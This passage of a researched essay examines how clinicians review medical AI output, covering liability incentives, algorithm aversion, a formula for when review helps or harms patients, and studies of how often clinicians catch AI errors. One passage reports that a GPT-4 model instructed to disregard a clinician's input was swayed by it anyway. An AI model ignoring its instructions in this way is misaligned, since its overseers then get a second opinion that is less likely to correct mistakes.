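(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a 7-point scale.)

US adults rated the doctor about 0.4 points higher when the doctor agreed with the AI, whichever dose the patient received. German physicians gave 0.76 points more for agreement when the dose was nonstandard, but their smaller difference for the standard dose could be chance. Among German adults, only the difference for the standard dose was clear. Doctors are therefore rated somewhat higher for agreeing with the AI, even when its advice has hurt the patient. The difference is modest, and every average is above the midpoint of 4, so people generally found even the least popular decision defensible. The answers date from 2023 and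 2024 and concern a single story.

Some written rules create similar incentives. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes a Shenzhen hospital's policy, under which a clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation is liable for any resulting harm. If the AI and the clinician are both wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review the case together and may divide the liability. The policy therefore makes following a wrong recommendation safer for the clinician than overriding a correct one. However, a clinician who skips the mandatory verification is also liable, so the policy does not reward blind agreement.

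In Japan, agreeing with the AI gives physicians less protection from liability. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* considers a physician who drops a correct suspicion to match an AI's finding of "no abnormality". Under a 2018 notice from the health ministry, AI is only a tool and the physician keeps final responsibility for the diagnosis.

American law is unsettled. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the American Medical Association wants legislation to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. This would shield doctors who could not verify the AI's advice. Depending on its wording, it could also give doctors more reason to agree with the AI, by protecting those who followed wrong advice but not those who rejected right advice.

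A hospital can benefit from having a physician visibly work alongside AI, even if that physician catches few of the AI's errors. Cambridge Judge Business School describes two experiments by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) on how the public reacts when hospital care injures someone. People held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to take legal action, if AI had played a part than if only a human doctor had. They reacted less strongly if the physician had combined the AI's input with an independent assessment.

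These studies all measure how other people judge doctors and hospitals, and clinicians may not respond to the incentives those judgments create. The German radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts they saw, so fear of blame did not stop them from disagreeing with the program.

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether responsibility changes what physicians do. They had 96 licensed physicians diagnose ten written cases, see a diagnosis from ChatGPT and revise their own if the two differed. Physicians who read that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% of the final diagnoses right, and a control group got 59.2%. Those who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6%, although with 24 people in each group this drop could be due to chance. A fourth group, prompted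 about responsibility when they and the AI disagreed, got 71.7%.

Making physicians solely responsible thus had no visible effect on accuracy, though reading a statement on a screen is much less frightening than facing a lawsuit. The fourth group may have done better by accepting more of the AI's good advice rather than by catching its mistakes, since its members also revised their diagnoses more often than the control group did.

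## The view that people trust AI too little and that review can do harm

Suppose a program reads 90 of 100 head scans correctly, and a radiologist working alone reads 80 correctly. Ten patients get a wrong result if the radiologist accepts every output, and 20 do if the radiologist ignores the program. Blind trust leads to fewer errors than ignoring the program whenever the program is more accurate than its supervisor. People who see distrust as the bigger problem believe that AI is already more accurate than its supervisors in many medical tasks, and that supervisors who overrule it or leave it unused therefore harm more patients than those who believe it too readily.

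In *Robophobia*, the legal scholar Woods argues that people tolerate enormous risk from one another but almost none from machines. Woods thinks an algorithm should be compared with the current method, since even a flawed algorithm may do better. The complaint dates back to the 1950s, when Paul Meehl urged clinicians, with little success, to predict patients' behaviour from statistical tables, which repeatedly did better than clinicians' intuitions.

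Much of Woods's medical evidence concerns patients. In several studies, people preferred a human provider even after reading that the human was less effective than the machine, and would pay significantly more for the human. Only 36% of the patients in a 2018 survey said they would consent to robot-assisted surgery. Woods also cites research in which people rated doctors who relied on computerised aids as less competent, which gives doctors a reason to avoid even aids they think are good.

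Woods's road safety figures are less convincing. Tesla reported one crash per 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous features on, compared with one per 492,000 miles for American driving in general. But drivers supervise those features, so human oversight may explain some of the difference. Drivers also tend to use them on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Woods also accepts that people sometimes rely too much on machines, including ones they distrusted at first.

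### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In five experiments, participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether the algorithm's or the person's future forecasts would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. Participants lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

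This looks like the collapse of trust that the perfect automation schema predicts. If so, expecting perfection may do more harm by making people abandon good programs than by making them accept bad outputs. Trusting an algorithm less after seeing it err is reasonable, but the participants were wrong to switch to a forecaster who erred more.

The same researchers reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This complicates the case against human review. If clinicians will only use a program they can overrule, getting them to use it at all may mean accepting some wrong overrides.

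People may also reject an algorithm before it has made any mistakes. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* describes nine studies in which Dietvorst and Bharti found that people care much more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one than about the difference between a bad forecast and a very bad one. People therefore favour the method that seems most likely to be almost exactly right, even if it is worse on average.

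For example, a program's forecasts of how long patients will stay in hospital might always be 2 days out, while a doctor's are exactly right for 4 patients in 10 and 4 days out for the others, an average error of 2.4 days. If people feel an error as its square root, being 4 days out feels only twice as bad as being 1 day out. The program's average felt error is then √2, or about 1.41, and the doctor's is 0.6 × √4, or 1.2, so the doctor seems better although the program's average error is smaller.

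Whether this preference is a mistake depends on the task. A hospital planning its beds should probably prefer the program. With a diagnosis, an answer that is nearly right may be as useless as one that is far off, and if so, the method that is exactly right more often is better. Dietvorst and Bharti think that people may refuse to use even the best possible algorithm in uncertain matters, including medical decisions, and that waiting for better technology will therefore not help.

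However, Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professional forecasters relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Clinicians are also professionals, so they may distrust algorithms more than their patients do.

### Programs that clinicians stop using

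A large British trial shows that a program can make little difference when few clinicians use it. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) tested a stethoscope that records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity. Three algorithms check the recording for a weakly pumping heart, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and valve disease. The researchers randomly assigned 96 general practices to receive training and use the device, and 109 to carry on as usual. Together the practices had about 1.55 million registered patients.

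After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the practices with the stethoscope was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so there was no clear difference. But 972 clinicians had made only 12,725 examinations with the device, about 13 each. Even if every examination was of a different patient, they reached fewer than 2% of the patients registered at those practices. If these patients were at average risk, doubling the detection rate among them would have raised the overall rate by less than 2%, too little for the trial to detect.

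Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that patients examined with an AI-enabled stethoscope received nearly twice as many new heart failure diagnoses as those who weren't. That suggests the device works, though doctors presumably used it more on patients they already suspected of having heart problems. Kelshiker told Medcalf that use declined in some practices because the device added steps to routine care and did not connect well with patients' electronic records.

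*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a similar decline in a busy emergency department during a four-week trial of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models. The trial included 1,138 patients across two parallel units, only one of which had the system. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but the share of doctors using the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Patients in both units stayed an average of 4.9 hours.

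Each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open the program by 28%. If the same decline applies every hour, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift has a 21% chance after four hours and a 7% chance after eight. Yesil blames fatigue, but doctors later in a shift may also have had more patients waiting. Neither explains why use fell from week to week, unless shifts became harder.

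Both cases support the claim that patients lose out when clinicians don't use a helpful program, but they are weaker evidence that clinicians distrust it. A doctor's trust in a program is unlikely to fall every afternoon and recover by the next morning, and the general practices complained about extra steps and poor record systems. The doctors using SHAKED also had about three times the odds of opening it for radiology consultations, so they seem to have judged when it was worth the effort. As with missed errors, time and workload may explain more of the low use than belief does.

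### When review makes results worse

A clinician who opens the program can still do harm by changing its correct outputs. If an AI reads 1,000 scans and is right 90% of the time, it gets 900 right and 100 wrong. A reviewer who wrongly overrides 5% of the correct outputs adds 45 new errors. The reviewer must then correct more than 45 of the AI's original 100 errors to do better than the AI alone.

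The same reasoning works for an AI with any error rate *e*. The reviewer's corrections, *c* × *e*, must outnumber the spoiled outputs, *f* × (1 − *e*), where *c* is the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. Dividing both sides by *e* gives the catch rate that the reviewer needs:

*c* > *f*(1 − *e*) / *e*

Even a reviewer who catches every error (*c* = 1) cannot help if *f* is *e* / (1 − *e*) or more. That limit is about 11% for an AI that is right 90% of the time and about 1% for one that is right 99% of the time.

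| AI's accuracy | Catch rate needed if *f* is 1% | Catch rate needed if *f* is 5% | Catch rate needed if *f* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | over 4% | over 20% | over 40% |
| 90% | over 9% | over 45% | over 90% |
| 95% | over 19% | over 95% | impossible |
| 99% | over 99% | impossible | impossible |

Reviewers who were a real help with last year's program can therefore do harm with this year's, without becoming any more careless. The rule also explains why supervision by Skitka's students added almost nothing. They caught about 47% of the aid's failures, but went wrong on about 5.6% of the events that it handled correctly, so they had to catch more than 41% to help at all. (Some of those wrong responses were probably slips of the hand and not decisions to overrule the aid.)

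A hospital can find out whether its reviewers fix more AI outputs than they make wrong by following up only the outputs they changed. It has to learn the right answer in those cases, which may take months.

The rule so far treats all errors as equally serious. If each error the reviewer corrects would have done *w* times as much harm as each error the reviewer adds, the required catch rate becomes *f*(1 − *e*) / (*w* × *e*). Suppose the AI's errors are missed brain bleeds, the reviewer's are unnecessary repeat scans, and a missed bleed does ten times as much harm. With a 90% accurate AI and a false override rate of 5%, the reviewer needs to catch only 4.5% of the AI's errors. But if the reviewer is the one who dismisses real bleeds, *w* is below one and the required rate rises. Anyone who claims that review does net harm in medicine therefore has to say which errors reviewers add, as well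 as how many. The share of errors that clinicians actually catch has to be measured in experiments.

### AI alone, clinicians alone and both together

One way to test the claim is to compare a clinician working with an AI against the AI alone. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did this with 70 American physicians, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its own analysis with the physician's and criticise both. One group saw the AI's analysis first, and the other saw it after writing down their own answers, which they could then revise.

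| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median of 89.5%, rounded.)

These are marks on a 19-point scale that covers the reasoning and proposed next steps as well as the final diagnosis, so 87% does not mean that the AI diagnosed 87% of patients correctly. The first row shows the second group's own answers before they saw the AI's. For the AI alone, graders marked 30 of its responses.

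Both groups clearly did better than clinicians without the AI. Neither did better than the AI alone, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The trial therefore gives no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI, and no good evidence that they did worse. These clinicians would have scored about 12 points lower if they had ignored the AI, while accepting everything it said would not have lowered their scores on average.

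An earlier trial by some of the same researchers, using the same cases, gives more support to the distrust view. Physicians with an ordinary chatbot did no better than physicians without one, and significantly worse than the chatbot alone. They may have dismissed good advice, but the researchers suggested that they lacked skill in prompting the chatbot. About a third of the physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later trial.

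In the later trial, when clinicians revised their answers after seeing the AI's analysis, their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first still finished 8.9 points ahead, on the same marks, of those who answered first. Answering first may have made clinicians reluctant to change their minds. The advantage of seeing the AI's analysis first is awkward for doctors, because mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

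The AI also tended to follow the clinician. When it received the clinician's answers along with the case, its own list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it worked first. Everett and colleagues had told the AI to disregard the clinician's input, but it was still influenced, which makes its second opinion less likely to correct the clinician's mistakes.

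Other trials favour using AI over ignoring it. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that physicians with a chatbot did better on several patient care tasks than physicians without one, and spent more time on their cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study, in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real emergency cases. From one patient's records, the model correctly flagged a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, as the likely cause of the illness.

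The largest gap comes from Microsoft's study in *Science* in October 2026. An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the method. A doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about a difficult published case, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals only the findings the doctor or AI asks for, and makes up plausible results for tests not in the original case. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another vetoes expensive tests that would add little.

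MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). If a generalist replaced all of the system's answers to the difficult cases with their own, accuracy would fall by more than half.

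That is an extreme kind of review, and the figures do not measure more selective review. A doctor who could never have solved a case may still notice that the AI has diagnosed appendicitis in someone whose appendix was removed years ago. If the AI is right 83% of the time and such a doctor wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers, the doctor needs to catch only about a quarter of its errors to be useful.

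### What simulated cases leave out

Critics reply that these tests take away much of what doctors are good at. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the first version of Microsoft's study kept its 21 physicians from using textbooks or consulting colleagues. Those physicians diagnosed only 20% of the cases. The later physicians could look things up and diagnosed 36%, still far behind the AI. Both groups were generalists. In practice, specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, and the study did not test them, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 points out in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026).

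By the time a case is written up, someone has also already done much of the clinical work. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their physicians did not have to take a history, examine anyone or choose tests, and that language models may have an advantage because they train on similar texts. The real emergency records in the OpenAI study only partly address this, since a nurse or doctor still had to decide what to ask and what to write down. A supervisor at the bedside can see when a patient is much sicker than the record suggests. Overriding the AI because of such information could well raise the catch rate, but a test in which the doctor and the AI read the same text cannot measure that benefit.

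Nori and colleagues note that none of the patients in their difficult cases were healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure how often the AI would find disease where there was none. In ordinary practice, stopping needless tests and treatment is a large part of a reviewer's work. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients, and that a hospital study is planned.

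The critics' other concern is accountability. In a simulation, nobody has to explain a mistake to a family or defend it in court. Patients may reasonably want a person who can do both. Everett and colleagues expect rules about human responsibility to shape how clinicians work with AI, no matter how capable it becomes. Accountability is therefore a reason to keep a doctor in charge even if the doctor does not make the results more accurate.

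Reviewing an AI's output can harm patients. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who catches 30% of its errors and overrides 5% of its correct outputs leaves 115 wrong results per 1,000 patients, compared with 100 from the AI alone. Someone who defends this review on grounds of accountability has to explain why accountability justifies the 15 additional wrong results. A hospital could keep the doctor answerable but require a colleague to agree before any override. That should prevent some bad overrides, though it would probably prevent some good ones too.

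## How often clinicians catch an AI's errors

To measure how often clinicians catch an AI's errors, researchers must know which outputs are wrong before the clinicians review them. They usually use cases with known answers and plant some of the errors themselves.

Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2023. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms and asked them to rate each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A suggested rating accompanied every image. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but no such product existed. The first ten suggestions were all right, to make the product look credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the results by experience:

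| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | Correct ratings overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

(The last column combines the other two in the proportions of the 40-image test, 28 right suggestions to 12 wrong ones.)

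The third column shows the catch rate. Even very experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating to more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. All three groups also gave a wrong rating to 18 to 20% of the mammograms that came with a right suggestion. Someone who copied every suggestion would have got 70% right, more than the two less experienced groups and about the same as the very experienced group.

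A wrong rating is not always a missed cancer, because radiologists often disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories. The figures also compare ratings made after wrong suggestions with ratings made after right ones, so they don't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated wrongly without a suggestion.

A small eye-tracking study, which Sánchez also reviews, does include that comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they found) was 39% with the AI and 71% without it. So they would have missed roughly three in ten of these cancers anyway, and they seem to have missed about another three in ten because the AI didn't mark them. The detection rate of Skitka's students fell by a similar amount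 when their aid failed to announce an event, although they were reading gauges and almost never missed an event unaided. The eye-tracking study had very few readers, and the researchers deliberately filled the test with AI errors.

### Wrong diagnoses in written cases

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted the AI, according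 to NEJM Clinician.

Accounts of this trial quote different percentages because it had two outcomes. The main one was a score for diagnostic reasoning, which covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The other outcome was whether the physician's first-choice diagnosis was right, which it was in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes the percentages for first-choice diagnosis, rounded.

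Both outcomes average over all six cases, although only three contained errors, so they understate the errors' effect. If the physicians given flawed advice did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, scoring 90.5%, they must have got about 62% of the altered cases right to average 76%. The errors would then have lowered their accuracy on the altered cases by nearly 30 points. The 62% is still not quite a catch rate, because some of these physicians never looked at the advice and so could not have caught its errors.

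The trial could not show whether AI training affects automation bias, as Sánchez points out, because everyone in it had taken the course. Ashoo reports that training made no difference, but untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial does show that physicians were still far from immune to automation bias after 20 hours of lessons about AI.

Trainees may be especially likely to miss an AI's errors. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians the records of real children and a program that highlights signs of autism and suggests a diagnosis. When the program was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 66.67%. These percentages appear to come from only about ten decisions, with trainees right in 0 of 4 and trained clinicians in 4 of 6. The trained clinicians did slightly better when the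 program was wrong than when it was right, which is probably chance. The direction of the gap between the groups agrees with the mammogram experiment, but there are too few decisions to estimate its size reliably.

### Smaller figures with other denominators

The 7% that Rosbach and colleagues found among pathology experts is a share of all the experts' answers, not of the AI's errors. It therefore can't be compared directly with these catch rates, although it looks far more reassuring.

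In one study, 28 experts each judged 20 tissue images with an AI's help, for a total of 560 estimates. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 cases, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong estimate when the AI was also wrong. Dividing 38 by 560 understates how often the AI's errors misled experts, because the 560 include images on which the AI was right. If the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for 5 of the 20 images (an invented figure), its errors could have misled experts in 140 cases, and 38 is 27% of those.

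Experts also changed 29 wrong answers to right ones that agreed with the AI. Changes that ended in agreement with the AI therefore did slightly more harm than good at the threshold, even though the experts' estimates became more accurate on average. Some of these changes might have happened without the AI, because pathologists vary widely on this task and the same expert may well give a different answer two weeks later.

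The experts had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. Harmful changes of mind were equally common with and without it, at 19 of 280 estimates each. But in those cases, the estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Experts also generally moved closer to the AI's figure when they were hurried.

In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both overreliance and aversion in one experiment. Three physicians assessed answers to 315 cases with images, mostly from examinations and textbooks. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 model with tools such as literature search and a clinical calculator, from the same model without tools, and from the older GPT-4o. For each case, a physician ranked the three answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. The researchers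 counted an answer as trusted only if the physician ranked it first.

With its tools, o3 was right in only 35% of these difficult cases. The physicians ranked 23.9% of its wrong answers first and failed to rank 4.6% of its right answers first. For the version without tools, these rates were 27.4% and 52.9%. Taken at face value, physicians rejected right answers far more often when the model showed them no sources.

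That reading is doubtful because physicians could rank only one answer first. When both versions of o3 were right, the researchers had to record one as distrusted. A slight preference for the answer with sources would produce a high "aversion" figure for the other, even if physicians rejected neither. Similarly, when all three models were wrong, one wrong answer still had to come first. The experiment shows more convincingly that visible sources did not protect the physicians from wrong answers. The physicians ranked 49 of the tool-using model's 205 wrong answers first.

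### False statements in drafts

The rate at which clinicians catch an AI's errors varies more when they check its text for false statements than when they make a diagnosis with its help. Ashoo describes a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical information that GPT-4o had written for simulated consultations. They found 15.8% of the false statements, and 13% of the clinicians found none.

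The junior clinicians also caught no more errors when a mistake would have been more dangerous, so it is hard to defend the errors they missed as the result of a sensible use of limited time. Perhaps they did look harder in those cases but lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong. Senior doctors may find more.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a paediatric emergency department that randomly assigned 153 children to discharge papers either assembled from the usual templates or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with an AI draft. Clinicians removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (27%).

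Both rates are imprecise because each is based on 22 errors. If each error was an independent test of the clinicians, the true rate could plausibly be from 61% to 93% for additions and from 13% to 48% for abbreviations. These ranges do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the 117 final records. Families understood the papers equally well in both groups.

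### Which errors get through

The emergency clinicians had just seen the child, so a sentence about a test nobody ordered would conflict with what they remembered, and they could delete it without looking anything up. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it replaces something that does belong in the record. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and either one looks normal in a list of past illnesses. To catch the error, the clinician has to check the original note even though nothing looks wrong.

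Some wrongly expanded abbreviations are easier to spot. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of AI advice in African primary care, reports that a program expanded "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". Evaluators found false content in 50 of the program's 1,469 responses, and 14 of those involved misidentified drugs or misread acronyms.

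Omissions are another error that is hard to notice. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports that, of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, 42% contained invented content and 47% left out something clinically relevant. False content was most common in the plan for the patient, while omissions clustered in the physical examination and the history of the complaint. A doctor who checks only whether each sentence is true will be looking for the wrong kind of error in the sections with the most omissions. Most of the errors were minor, with an average harm score of 0.57 out of 7, and only three had the potential for permanent harm or worse.

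Doctors are also used to treating clumsy writing as a hint that the content may be poor, but language models rarely write clumsily. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which acute care physicians were willing to act on well-written summaries of research that was entirely made up.

The effort of checking matters too. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped doctors find cancers and polyps in large trials because it marks a place on an image that takes only a moment to check. A diagnosis written in fluent sentences takes almost as much reasoning to check as to make. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the study of German radiologists, who rejected more than half of the program's alerts after looking at the marked regions. It also fits the mammogram experiment, at least in that a suggested rating covers the whole image and gives the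 radiologist no particular place to look.

Ashoo divides the checking of a written recommendation into three steps. The doctor confirms that the cited sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, then that the AI has interpreted them properly, and finally that its conclusion follows and suits the patient. The first step is quick. But the conclusion can be wrong even if every citation is accurate, and checking it may require the doctor to reconstruct the whole argument, in which case the AI has saved very little work.

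Some AI failures are invisible to even the most careful individual reviewer. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of life-threatening reactions to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor can catch a false alert and dismiss it. But doctors see alerts one patient at a time, as Sánchez notes, so they can't tell from a few alerts how often the program fails, and they are even less able to count the patients it never flagged.

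Hospitals can also decide that human review is too weak a safeguard against a given type of error. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a Taiwanese system that sometimes made up an average body temperature when it organised patients' vital signs. An invented temperature, such as 37.1, looks the same as a measured one. The developers told the model to use only recorded values and required nurses to check and confirm every note. They still judged the risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded numbers directly.

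### Why counting edits does not measure safety

Hospitals can easily record how often clinicians change an AI's drafts, but a high number does not prove that they are checking the drafts thoroughly. In the paediatric trial, clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%), yet 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviations were still there when they signed.

An edit count includes changes of style, and leaves out every error the reviewer did not notice. Two invented doctors who each review 100 drafts containing 20 errors show how misleading it can be:

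| | Drafts edited | Errors corrected | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A** | 85 | 4 | 20% |
| **Doctor B** | 18 | 16 | 80% |

A hospital that rewarded doctors for editing AI drafts would favor one who rewrites sentences to suit their taste over one who leaves the wording alone but checks the facts against the chart.

Edits can also make a draft worse. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, summarises a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote 300 discharge notes by hand and another 300 with an AI's help. On a five-point scale for completeness, the handwritten notes scored 4.03, the AI-assisted notes 4.23, and the AI's unedited drafts 4.34. The physicians had apparently removed some useful information along with whatever they corrected. The loss is small, and a shorter note may be easier to use, but anyone measuring diligence by the number of edits would have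 counted these removals in the physicians' favour.

To measure the catch rate, someone has to compare the unedited draft with the patient's record, list the errors, and check which remain in the signed version. Yesil recommends that hospitals do this. The same work would show how many correct statements the reviewer made wrong, which is needed for the false override rate. The comparison takes much longer than counting edits, and the person doing it can also miss errors.

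### How far the laboratory results carry over

The AI was wrong in 30% of the test cases in the mammogram experiment and in half of the cases seen by Qazi's physicians who received flawed advice. Real systems err far less often in routine documentation. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes for errors. They found false content in 1.47% of the sentences, but 44% of the false statements could have affected diagnosis or treatment. In the African study, 3.4% of responses contained false content.

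Researchers use high error rates to limit the number of cases each participant must read. If an AI were wrong once in 100 cases, a radiologist would have to read 1,200 mammograms to encounter 12 errors. But someone who encounters an error every third case has plenty of warning that the AI is unreliable, and may check its output more. People also overlook rare targets more often than common ones. Both effects suggest that clinicians would catch a smaller share of errors in hospitals than in the laboratory.

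The false override rate presumably changes as well. If the very experienced radiologists kept their catch rate of 45.5% and their false override rate of 17.7% with an AI that was wrong in 3 of every 100 cases, they would correct one or two errors and introduce about 17. But radiologists who found the AI right nearly every time would probably overrule it much less. Multiplying a catch rate from one of these experiments by the error rate of a real program therefore doesn't give a reliable forecast.

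The same calculation can still show how rarely a reviewer with a low catch rate must introduce errors to do more good than harm. If 1.47% of sentences are false and a reviewer catches 15.8% of those, as the junior clinicians did, the reviewer removes more errors than they add only if they make fewer than about 1 in 420 true sentences false. That may be achievable with notes, where most people leave a true sentence alone, but it would be very hard with scans.

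Written cases leave out the interruptions that could hinder a reviewer and the bedside information that could help one. Qazi's physicians did not have to leave for more urgent patients and had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. The paediatric trial avoids this problem because its clinicians were discharging real children. They caught 24 of the 44 errors of the two types combined, far better than the junior clinicians in the simulation, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the difference to the real setting.

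Most of the language models in these studies are old. Kornblith's summaries came from GPT-4, and Qazi's trial and the *npj Digital Medicine* study both used GPT-4o. A follow-up to Qazi's trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, lists ChatGPT-5.1. The model's age matters most in studies of how often it errs. A better model would have made little difference to studies like Qazi's trial, where researchers planted the errors. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so reviewers have less to catch. But if the crude mistakes disappear first, the remaining ones will be harder to notice, and the share of errors that reviewers catch could fall while patients become safer.

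A short experiment also cannot show how reviewers change after months of working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose centres introduced AI that points out polyps during colonoscopy. In procedures done without the AI, the share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. Sánchez warns that the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. If the doctors did lose some skill, however, experiments on people new to an AI will overestimate how often daily users catch its errors.

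## Whether belief in the machine explains the missed errors

In surveys, hardly any clinicians say they think AI makes no errors. If that belief were why they miss its errors, more of them would probably say so.

### What clinicians say about AI errors

In *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* (2025), 742 of 941 physicians at American academic institutions (78.9%) named clinical errors by AI as a reservation about using it, making this the most common reservation. Some physicians also doubt the AI tools their patients use. Of the 393 surveyed in *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient* (2026), one strongly agreed that health information from AI is reliable, 78 agreed, 185 were neutral and 129 disagreed.

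Paediatric emergency physicians in Saudi Arabia were more positive, with 60% agreeing in *Perceptions of large language models in medical education and clinical practice* (2025) that ChatGPT's medical answers were generally accurate. But agreeing that the answers are generally accurate implies that some are wrong.

In an international survey from late 2024, 91.8% of respondents had encountered false medical statements from an AI, and 84.7% thought such statements could harm patients. Only 23 of the 75 participants were physicians, which weakens the survey as evidence about clinicians. Another 29 were researchers, and 15 were data scientists or analysts. The detailed results also mention only 37 people who had encountered false statements, about half of the 70 who completed the questionnaire. If the 91.8% figure is right, most of the 30 participants who expressed high trust in AI tools had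 encountered false statements from one.

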